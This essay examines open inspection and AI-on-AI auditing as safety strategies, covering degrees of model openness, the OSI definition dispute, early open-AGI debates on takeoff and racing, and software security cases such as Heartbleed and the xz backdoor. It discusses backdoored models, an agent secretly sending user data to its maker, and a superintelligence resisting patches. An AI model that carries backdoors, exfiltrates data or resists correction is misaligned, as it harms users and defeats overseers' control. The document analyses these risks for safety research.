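# Open inspection and mutual auditing as safety strategies for advanced AI

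## The proposal, and what there is to open in an AI system

Open inspection and mutual auditing are two strategies for making advanced artificial intelligence safer. Under open inspection, developers publish their AI systems so that outsiders can examine them, much as programmers examine open-source software. Under mutual auditing, AI systems test and monitor other AI systems and report faults, much as one government agency audits another. Supporters often put the two forward together, but they are separate claims, and either could be true while the other is false:

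- Claim A: open inspection of AI systems lowers the risk they pose.
- Claim B: having AI systems check other AI systems lowers the risk they pose.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued for open-source AI in a 2008 paper, and claim A now has a wide following. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts in San Francisco in November 2024. They conclude that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many parties build their own safeguards, and bringing more than one culture into oversight. The hosts, Mozilla and Columbia University, had earlier coordinated an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison", so the paper is better evidence of what supporters of openness believe than of whether openness improves safety.

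Both claims are meant to deal with hidden faults, misaligned goals, and abuse of AI by a small group that controls it, but the remedy looks rather different in each case.

A model may give dangerous answers to prompts that its developers never tried. It may also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For these hidden faults, claim A rests on the many-eyes argument, the idea that people find and fix faults sooner when many of them can look independently. Claim B rests on an AI auditor's ability to run far more tests than a human team.

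A system has misaligned goals when its behaviour serves ends that its developers did not intend. Such a system may still perform well in their tests. Open inspection would let outsiders run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. AI auditors could keep monitoring the system after release, at the speed it works.

When a small group abuses its control of AI, the suspect is the developer. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI agent secretly sends it users' data. Publication gives evidence to people the company does not employ. It also lets others run the system, so that no one group has sole possession of it, although the paper notes that few organisations can afford to train a large model of their own. Here Claim B draws on what the writer David Brin calls reciprocal accountability, in which rivals keep one another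 honest by exposing each other's wrongdoing. An AI auditor would be of little use if it answered only to the group under suspicion.

### From training data to weights

How much inspection can help depends on what there is to inspect. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers make one by running a very large body of text, the training data, through a training pipeline, which is the code, settings and procedures that turn data into a working model. The pipeline first cleans the data by removing unwanted material, duplicates and questions that the developers want to keep for testing.

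Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training code looks up the token that actually followed and computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. The error is about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The code then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to more text. After an enormous number of these steps, the developers train the model on narrower material, such as mathematics and computer code, then on examples of instructions and good answers, and finally in a stage that rewards better answers over worse ones. The final values of the internal numbers, of which there are often billions, are the weights, and they determine how the model behaves.

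The main difference from ordinary software is that nobody writes the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts them with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that people program the kernel, developers can read its source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from that code. If a line of source code blocks a login after a wrong password, a reviewer can find the line and judge whether it is correct. No single weight corresponds to a rule like that. Zingg and colleagues describe the weights as having no clear semantic link to the model's behaviour.

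People can read individual documents in the training data, but there is far too much data for people or automated tools to examine in depth, and reading it would not reveal exactly how the finished model will behave. Most of the pipeline is code. Some models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, have come with malicious loading scripts, and reviewers can catch those as they would any other bad code. The comparison with open-source software therefore fits the pipeline well, the data only partly, and the weights hardly at all.

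### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish the weights, the data and the pipeline in any combination. Zingg and colleagues sorted the models available in October 2026 by which of these were published. The table's examples come from their work, except for GPT-6 Astra, which Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* lists as closed.

| Degree of openness | Weights | Training data | Pipeline | Example |
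|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface only | Closed | Closed | Closed | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open weights and open data | Open | Open | Closed | Zamba2 (Zyphra) |
| Open weights and open pipeline | Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Fully transparent | Open | Open | Open | OLMo (Ai2) |

With interface access, a user can send prompts and read the answers, but has to trust that the company is still running the model it advertised. With open weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model privately and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Zingg and colleagues found no notable model whose data or pipeline was open but whose weights were closed.

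Open data and an open training pipeline allow work that weights alone do not. Ai2, a research institute, released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with the materials from each stage of its development. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to an Olmo model's training data and then watched the model memorise and forget it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

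Even the term "fully transparent" is inexact. Zingg and colleagues count data as open when the developer has published a large portion of it, so NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 qualifies although NVIDIA held back data it had no right to redistribute. Some developers publish web links instead of the data, and the linked pages can change or disappear. Many also train partly on text from another, less open model, and a model can pick up traits from the model whose output it trains on.

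Open weights are now common. Clubic cites a catalogue of 2 November 2026 in which 131 of 255 ranked language models had them. But closed models took the top fifteen places for performance, and Clubic describes complete openness as rare. If the most capable systems are also the most dangerous, outsiders currently have the least access to the systems that most need inspection. One attempt to narrow this gap is K2 Horizon, a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, which the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released in September 2026 with data, code and checkpoints. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the institute's founder, Eric Xing, wanted it to show that open models can perform competitively.

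### The Open Source Initiative's definition

Developers often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. OSI tried to settle the term in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, as the Open Source Initiative words it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to release three things:

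- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information is a description of the data, some of which the developer may withhold. The Open Source Initiative distinguishes four kinds of data. Developers must share data that the law lets them share. They must say where to get data that is publicly viewable, or that a third party supplies or sells. They must fully describe data that they cannot share. If that data is patient records, for example, a hospital must be able to use the description to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

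OSI's reasons are mostly legal. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) notes that EU copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted material but doesn't give them the right to redistribute it, and that patients may consent to one use of their data but not to its publication. OSI argues that open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche if the definition required developers to release every training document. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 failed.

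Many free-software advocates rejected the compromise. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that it does not ensure that the public can reproduce these systems, and accused OSI of shaping the definition around existing models. A contributor to a mailing list for the Linux distribution Debian (2024) linked the issue to safety: "No data, no trust. No data, no security." A year later, the news site FOSS Force (2025) reported that two early critics, Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition for software, had not changed their minds.

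OpenForum Europe defends the data requirement from the same worry. It argues that because people cannot understand a model by looking at it, as they can with source code, they need information about its data to study it for things like bias. That is true, and a good description of the data will help with bias, but it will not help much with sabotage. A reviewer who wants to know whether somebody slipped poisoned documents into the training set, or whether the answers to a benchmark test leaked into it, has to search the documents themselves. On this narrow point the critics are right. OSI is also right that full publication was never possible for a model trained on medical records. OSI did not write the definition as a safety standard, and in its own answers it leaves responsible development to "a separate conversation".

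People also disagree about whether openness comes in degrees. OSI treats "open source" as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. This suits lawmakers, because the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models and somebody has to decide which models qualify. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* describes a gradient, with separate judgements for data, code, weights and documentation. The gradient is more useful for working out what a reviewer can check, because two models that both miss OSI's threshold may give a reviewer very different materials to examine.

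The dispute over data continues. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) found no consensus on data licences, or even on who should arbitrate them. In November, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

### Four meanings of "transparency"

People use the word "transparency" for at least four things: publishing the system itself (its weights, data or pipeline); disclosing facts about it, such as test results or where the data came from; understanding its inner workings well enough to explain why it behaves as it does; and being able to reproduce it by repeating its training.

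DeepSeek V4 is transparent in the sense of publication, because anyone can download the model and read its weights, but its training data and pipeline are closed. A person who has only the weights cannot use them to learn what text the company used, explain why the model gave a particular answer, or repeat the training.

Publishing the rest would supply the missing facts about training but leave the model about as hard to understand as before. It would make the model reproducible only in a weak sense. Xing told Reuters that researchers can use the K2 Horizon release to retrace the models' development and reproduce results. With enough money and hardware, they can follow the recipe and should get a similar model. A reviewer of ordinary software can do a much stronger check by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the two copies bit by bit, which exposes any secret change.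 Zingg and colleagues explain that this fails for language models because training is non-deterministic. The same code and data will almost certainly give different weights the second time, so a mismatch proves nothing. Clubic's description of OLMo as a model that one can rebuild and audit from end to end is therefore true only in the weaker sense. Users of a fully transparent model still have to take the developer's word that the published weights came from the published data.

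### Who sees what, and who may say so

Publication is only one way of letting other people check a system. Open publication gives everyone the same material and lets anyone say anything about it without permission, but nobody is required to examine it.

In a confidential audit, a few chosen people examine a system under an agreement with its developer that sets what they may reveal. They may see far more than the public does, especially if they are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Zingg and colleagues observe that a closed developer can gain some of the benefits of openness by letting a government audit its model under a non-disclosure agreement, though fewer people will then scrutinise the model.

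Scholarly peer review is narrower than either. An editor picks a few referees, who read a manuscript about the system but usually don't handle the system. Their reports normally go to the editor and the authors. If the journal accepts the paper, the public can read and criticise the published version.

Suppose a model contains a backdoor. An independent researcher who finds it in a published model can announce it the same day, which informs attackers as well as users. An auditor who finds it tells the company, and the public learns of it only if the audit agreement or the company allows. A referee reviewing a paper about the model would probably never find it, because the manuscript does not contain the weights.

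## The early case for open-source AI and its first critics

The early arguments for open-source AI predate large language models. They concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match people across the whole range of mental work, and the superintelligent machines that might follow it. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had little doubt that such machines would arrive this century. He worried that AI might turn against humanity and that a small group might use it to rule everyone else. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he argued that publishing the design would discourage corruption, help people find errors, and make political cooperation easier.

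### Hibbard's argument

The argument about corruption runs roughly as follows:

1. In a specialised society, experts often act as agents for other people. Legislators decide on behalf of citizens, and executives on behalf of shareholders.
2. Any agent may become corrupt, serving his own interests at the expense of the people he represents.
3. An essential tool against corruption is transparency, which means letting people know their agents' decisions and circumstances.
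4. Superhuman AI will affect humanity more profoundly than any earlier technology. Its designers and funders therefore act for all of humanity, "whether they like it or not".
5. With stakes this high, the temptation to corruption will be intense.
6. Law and public opinion should therefore treat these people as humanity's agents and make them be transparent, which includes publishing the design.

The weak point is the step from 3 to 6. Premise 3 is about what the agents decide and who pays them, while the conclusion adds the design of the machine. A company could publish its funding, goals and board minutes and still keep its code secret. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) came closer to supplying the missing step with the example of Volkswagen, which trade secrecy had allowed to claim that its emissions software did one thing when it did another.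 Outsiders who can't examine a company's software can't check what the company says about it. This is a good reason for an independent party to examine the design, but it doesn't follow that everyone must be able to.

The argument about errors came out of a dispute over mathematical proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed designing an AI with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. The researcher Shane Legg countered with a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted a proof about the AI's intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg, arguing that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof about intentions also requires a proof about achievements.

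That doesn't seem to follow, since a doctor can be certain to try to save a patient without being certain to succeed. But Hibbard's recommendation doesn't depend on it. If no proof is possible, he thought the next best approach was for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. If a proof is possible, it may contain mistakes, which mathematicians find best when proofs are published openly. Outsiders would also need the design to check that it meets the proof's conditions. Hibbard did not estimate how many flaws these people would find, so their inspection could still fall far short of a proof.

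His political argument was that openness would set a cooperative tone and reassure the public that experts they trust took part in the decisions. He drew on his experience with Vis5D, an open-source program for displaying data in three dimensions that he had released in 1989. He found its users generous and helpful, while the community around a proprietary system in his department was troubled by mistrust. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it also came from a field where nobody stood to gain much power by behaving badly.

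### His answer to the misuse objection

Publishing a design may help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. Hibbard answered that benign and competent people would have to out-compete them, and that the "good guy" AIs would work to stop the bad ones. His second point partly anticipates claim B, though he had in mind something closer to policing than auditing.

The answer needs several things to be true:

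- Progress has to be gradual. Hibbard expected the public to have plenty of time to get used to voice interfaces and household robots before AI reached human level. After that there might be years or even decades before an explosive increase in intelligence, because an artificial brain would have to learn by interacting with the world.
- The benign side has to have more resources. He thought AI would very likely appear first in a liberal democracy, and that democratic governments controlled far greater technological resources than any other institution.
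- Those governments have to use their resources well, which he thought would require a broad public movement for AI that benefits everyone.
- A good AI has to be able to stop a bad one of similar ability. Hibbard did not argue for this, and it could fail if attack turns out to be much easier than defence.

Gradual progress matters most, because if a machine could go from human level to overwhelming superiority in a week, voters, governments and friendly AIs would not have time to respond.

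Hibbard also thought it was misleading to compare AI to nuclear and biological weapons, where secrecy has arguably served humanity well. Such weapons only kill and harm, so elites who use them lose productive capacity and legitimacy. An elite with superhuman AI could use it selfishly without those losses, and could also use it to prevent others from building their own. This is a strong argument against leaving AI to a few people, but it does not show that giving it to everyone is safe.

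### Goertzel and Pitt, and the petition of 2016

Other supporters of openness were more tentative. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they said that their preference for open development was intuitive and that they could not argue for it rigorously. They distrusted self-appointed elites and thought a closed project would find it very hard to get as much criticism as public code does. They also doubted that secrecy would keep AGI out of bad hands, because somebody might subvert a secret project's leaders or seize the project by force, or a member might defect.

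Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. But they argued that much dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because their members tend to lack the skill to turn it into working technology. They conceded that nobody could say how much protection this gives. The protection also depends on the engineering being hard, and a person who downloads a finished model needs much less skill than one who builds a system from published ideas.

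One of their nine proposals was a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct a member that went wrong. They thought this would work better if the AGIs could easily inspect one another's minds, which favours systems that store knowledge in explicit, readable form. They acknowledged that most researchers doubted a fully explicit system could reach advanced AGI. They also accepted that the community would offer no protection if one member rapidly became far more powerful than the rest while its ethics changed.

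In 2016 Goertzel and Hibbard joined three co-authors in launching a petition with the Ethiopian firm iCog Labs. Their accompanying article, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, called for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. On how AI works, they repeated the many-eyes argument, with Linux as the model. Experimental systems had already reached their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions, and the authors wanted the world's computer scientists to look for such faults.

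They also worried about how AI would be used. Internet companies were building models of their users to sell them products and political candidates, and a future AI might slip persuasion into ordinary conversation. If people knew about this, they could resist it. Hibbard wrote that he feared social manipulation more than any other outcome because it follows so naturally from current practice. But publishing an AI system wouldn't by itself reveal this kind of abuse. The same model can tutor a child or promote a political candidate, so outsiders would also need to know who is paying the company and what for.

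### Alexander on the careless builder

In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its work with everyone. When asked whether this would help a villain, Altman answered, much as Hibbard had in 2008, that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. The blogger Scott Alexander responded with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

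Alexander thought people should worry less about someone using the first superintelligence for evil than about someone building it carelessly, because anyone who could control it at all would already have solved the hardest problem. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good published his work before making it safe, Dr. Amoral could download it and switch it on, so the least careful person would determine how much testing the AI got.

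Alexander explicitly stated the argument's two conditions. One is a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming ability. He expected one because small biological differences seem to have had enormous effects. On an imaginary scale of animal intelligence, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and modern humans at 100. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from cow to human by raising the number of simulated neurons, and to superintelligence by increasing that number tenfold.

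The other condition is that advanced AI is hard to control. A company can patch a mapping program that sends drivers off a cliff, but a machine more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. Developers would have to test it early, and publication would take away the time to do so. Alexander agreed that openness makes sense where progress is slow and control is easy, because it stops any one group from gaining too much power, but he didn't think that danger was comparable to the likely destruction of the human race.

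Hibbard's reply in March 2016 argued mainly against a hard takeoff. He believed that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and that it would already use them fairly efficiently. This would leave little room for either resources or efficiency to grow explosively. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, and a machine's need to interact with the world limits how fast it can acquire that knowledge.

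He had a more specific answer to the idea of adding zeros. Network diameter, a measure of how many connections separate one neuron from another, stays at about 2.6 across mammal brains that differ in volume by four orders of magnitude. This is possible because larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI works in a similar way, each added neuron will cost more than the last, though a company with enough money might pay for it.

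Hibbard thought a secret project like Dr. Amoral's would be exposed by its use of resources and its dealings with the world, and that governments backed by public opinion could then stop it. His allies Goertzel and Pitt had been less hopeful, writing that monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible once its value became obvious, partly because it leaves fewer physical traces than a nuclear test. Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Alexander had trusted governments to regulate companies that abused AI, but Hibbard replied that such a complex technology was ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

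If only a few institutions can run advanced AI, as Hibbard argued in his reply, publication will not give ordinary people their own AIs, though Musk and Altman hoped it would. Hibbard accepted this and expected a world shaped by a few large AIs, so his case for openness rests on oversight.

### Reading the code and running it

A simpler objection, common on internet forums, is that anyone who can read the source code of a nearly finished AGI can also launch it, so Dr. Amoral need not be a rival researcher. While the code is secret, one group decides whether the safety measures are good enough, but once it is published, every group with enough hardware decides separately, perhaps after changing the AI's goals. Everyone is then exposed to the hastiest group's decision. Copying the code to make an ethical version would not stop somebody else's dangerous AI, though it is a good remedy when a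 software company mistreats its customers.

Critics raised similar worries about the petition, and Goertzel answered them in *Transparent AGI* (2016). He granted that any given AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group, but denied that open and closed development would produce the same AGI. An open project would draw on a more diverse set of people, without commercial goals to bias them towards some risks and away from others, and he expected the result to be sturdier and more beneficial. The right comparison would then be between a better AGI that anyone can take and a worse one that a closed group owns. Openness makes it more likely that a malicious group gets hold of an AGI, but on this view closed development makes accidents more likely among well-meaning groups, and especially among groups with narrow commercial or military aims.

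Goertzel accepted that if AGI comes from one simple trick, there is a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. If AGI comes from many components developed over years, outsiders have more to contribute, and employees changing jobs will spread the secrets anyway.

This is a fair challenge to people who treat the choice as obvious, and Goertzel didn't claim to have a decisive argument. But his comparison assumes that open development would produce a much safer system, and his evidence for that was the quality of large open-source software projects. Even a much safer system may not help if its users can remove what makes it safe.

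### Bostrom on racing

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took a broader view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017). He distinguished two problems, and openness can help with one while making the other worse. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good.

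His main worry was that open-source AI would lead to a race. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose an AI is ready but needs another six months of work before it can be controlled. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken. A safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower poses the same problem.

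More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that each team has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards. With two teams, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With twenty, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later forum post, used similar reasoning to argue that OpenAI, by sharing its results, was making it easier for others to become close competitors of Google's DeepMind, including some that might care less about safety.

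Bostrom agreed that a closer race makes it less likely that a single developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. But he described a case where openness helps a small group take over. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p^k*. A team of *n* people has a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten people, it is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing and about 290 times as likely when three are.

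Secrecy favours large organisations, which can find all the necessary ideas themselves. When everyone shares ideas and only the last one is missing, a small group has a much better chance of finding it first. If enough hardware is already available, that group could end up in control. Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic, but it shows that open research does not necessarily spread power.

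He also doubted that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check. Developers who share code may build similar AIs with the same flaw, and AIs that restrain one another will not necessarily protect humans. His argument contradicts Hibbard's hope for the good AIs.

Bostrom's best argument for openness was about self-deception. A developer who overestimates an AI's abilities soon finds out, but one who overestimates its safety may get no warning. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may also have less to gain from cutting corners. For this reason he judged the different kinds of openness separately:

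| What the developer opens | Effects Bostrom expected | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Benefits spread sooner, but the final race is closer | Good in the near term, risky as advanced AI approaches |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Outsiders contribute work and independent views | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but the race may get worse | Mixed |
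| Goals, plans and governance | Developers trust one another more and have less reason to rush | Generally good |

Hibbard's agency argument most directly supports the last row, which is about the people in charge. His argument about errors depends on the first row, where Bostrom saw the most danger.

Neither Hibbard nor Goertzel answered Bostrom by name in 2016, but they did address racing. Goertzel and colleagues argued in the petition article that groups who feel they are falling behind may put the public at risk, and that transparency would let the public see this and act. This argument supports revealing plans and capabilities, and Bostrom would readily have agreed with that. It gives weaker support for publishing code, which may speed up rivals before the public acts. Goertzel's point about leaks is a better reply, because if secrets get out within months, secrecy will not give Bostrom's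 careful developer the six months it needs. Goertzel added that a closed military project could itself set off an arms race.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought it would be extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run an AGI, but also a bad idea to release none of it, partly because sharing some of the code is likely to help safety. She suggested as a compromise that a developer could publish the objective function, the code that defines the AI's goal, and withhold the optimisation code that makes the AI good at achieving it, so that the public could judge the goal without being able to build the AI.

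### How the assumptions have fared

Hibbard was right that the public would get to know less capable AIs first. People have used voice assistants and chatbots for years, and AI has not gone from cow-level intelligence to superintelligence in a month, as it does in Alexander's example. But the takeoff dispute was mainly about what happens once machines can do the work of AI researchers, and gradual progress before that point cannot settle it.

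Hibbard's political predictions were less accurate. He expected democratic governments to win the race with an open design, and in 2016 he took DeepMind's open-source releases as a sign that the best developers did not want to work in secret. Private companies now lead, and the strongest models are closed. OpenAI is among the companies that changed course. An early internal email, which it later published, acknowledged that openness could help an unscrupulous builder in a hard takeoff, and suggested becoming less open as AI drew nearer. Bostrom had described this option of starting open and closing later. He had also pointed out that if a developer can withdraw its openness, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share the benefits.

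Bostrom's prediction about racing is harder to check. Developers do compete closely, but the leading ones keep their models closed. A race evidently doesn't require openness, although published research and open weights may have made this one closer.

Both sides assumed that an advanced AI would be source code a competent programmer could read, and of their assumptions this one has held up worst. Hibbard imagined a community checking a design against a proof, and Alexander imagined somebody changing one number in the code. Modern developers instead produce trained weights, which are far harder to interpret but no harder to copy. This weakens the case for inspection and strengthens the forum objection, because a stranger with the weights can run or alter the model without understanding it. Hibbard was right that few institutions could afford to create the most advanced systems, but anyone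 who receives the finished weights avoids the cost of training them.

The change also affects Krakovna's compromise. The pretraining objective is the error formula −log *p*, which reveals almost nothing about how the finished model will treat people. That depends much more on the data and on which answers the developers reward later, so the public would need to see those. On the other hand, a developer can now publish its training code and keep the weights, though Zingg and colleagues found no notable example of this. A careless builder would still have to find the data and pay for the training, so supporters of openness could ask for the code with much less risk than Alexander feared.

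## Open code and security: the argument from many reviewers

Supporters of open-source AI borrowed the many-eyes argument from computer security, where people have tested it for decades. Those tests show that the argument holds only when many conditions are met, but they don't settle whether it holds for trained models, because they involved programs that people write and can read.

### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and Raymond

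In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La Cryptographie Militaire* that a military cipher system must remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that sender and receiver share, has to stay secret. An army can quickly replace a key that the enemy has captured, but replacing a secret design means inventing a new system and retraining everyone who uses it. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. He admitted that this was pessimistic but thought it realistic in the long run, since enemies tend to find out how a system works.

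Neither man claimed that designers should publish their designs. A general could follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep the design secret, provided the cipher would stay secure if an enemy obtained the design.

The claim about publication came much later, in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a late-1990s essay by the programmer Eric Raymond about how volunteers built Linux. Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He was predicting what people will do, whereas Kerckhoffs was giving advice about design. A secret program satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle if it would stay secure once published, even if no outsider ever reads it. Publishing a program with a master password written into its code may get the mistake noticed, but the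 program still violates the principle.

So a person who shows that secrecy is a poor basis for security has not yet shown that outsiders will find the faults in whatever a developer publishes. That requires five further premises:

1. Independent people look at the code.
2. They can recognise a fault when they see it.
3. They report it to somebody who can fix it.
4. That person fixes it.
5. Users install the fix before attackers exploit the fault.

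A fault is resolved safely only if all five conditions hold for it. If each condition held for 80% of faults, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about 33% (0.8⁵).

### Heartbleed, and whether anyone looks

OpenSSL is a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2012 its developers released a version with a fault in the "heartbeat", a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

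The faulty code was public for about two years before a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the problem. They announced it in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. Any security reviewer would know to look for a missing length check, so the most likely explanation is that hardly any had read this code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

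The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had warned of this a decade earlier in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He pointed out that a component's security depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, not what it could get in theory, and that volunteers mostly want to fix the failures that irritate them. Heartbleed irritated nobody, because it was triggered only by messages that misstated their own length, and legitimate software doesn't send those. Raymond's testers find faults by running into them, but someone has to look for a security fault because it may never show up in ordinary use.

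### OpenBSD, and whether reviewers recognise a fault

Lack of attention can't explain every old fault. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, have audited their own code since the 1990s. Yet Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model built by their employer, Anthropic, found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD. The fault allows a stranger to crash machines over the network.

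The fault is in code that keeps track of which pieces of a message have arrived. The code lacks one check, which is harmless by itself. A later step fails only if a number is both below one limit and above another. This can happen because the computer stores these numbers in a fixed amount of space, so they wrap round like an odometer, though a human reader would reasonably conclude that it can't. Because the check is missing, an outsider can supply a number so far out of range that both comparisons are true.

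Carlini and colleagues gave the model the source code on an isolated computer and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They had the model rank the files by how likely each was to contain one, then assigned separate copies to different files. Each copy read the code, looked for possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to test them. Another copy screened the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

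They also report a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had tested for years with millions of random files to see what would crash it. They think one advantage of AI models is that it is practical to run them on every important file, including those a human reviewer would skip on the assumption that somebody had already checked them. Such skipping is a problem for the many-eyes argument, and adding reviewers won't solve it, because the more reviewers a project seems to have, the more reasonable that assumption will seem to each of them.

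Anthropic has an interest in making its model look exceptional. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* disputes that the model is exceptional, citing a test in which all eight open-weight models detected another of its celebrated finds, a fault in the FreeBSD operating system. The test may not show that these models are equal to Anthropic's, because recognising a fault in a passage somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole operating system. But if cheap models can do even the easier task, the ability to recognise subtle faults is becoming much less scarce.

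### Reporting a fault

A person who finds a flaw can report it, publish it, sell it, or keep it for later use. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish it after there has been time for a fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a fix arrives sooner, about 45 days after the fix.

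The deadline puts pressure on the developer. Anderson thought that little might get done without it, and recalled one company that spent the entire grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Some companies have tried to stop publication altogether. Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed flaws in cash-machine systems as expert witnesses, and in February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting them. The three published just before the hearing, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times. Anderson also wrote that the US government preferred to hear about some flaws first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while before they were fixed.

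Many companies now run bug bounties, setting rules for what outsiders may test and paying those who report flaws. These programmes also give finders some legal protection, but they don't require open code. Carlini and colleagues looked for flaws in closed browsers and operating systems under the rules of such programmes.

### The xz backdoor

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the people who receive the report are honest. The xz case, in 2024, was one where they weren't.

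Most Linux systems include xz Utils, a set of compression tools that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained for years. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. It interfered with the program that administrators use to log in remotely, so anyone with a particular key could run commands on an affected machine. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* describes it as a flaw that could have given hackers administrative control of millions of systems.

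Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted the release. He did not report the fault to the xz project, because one of its maintainers appeared to be involved.

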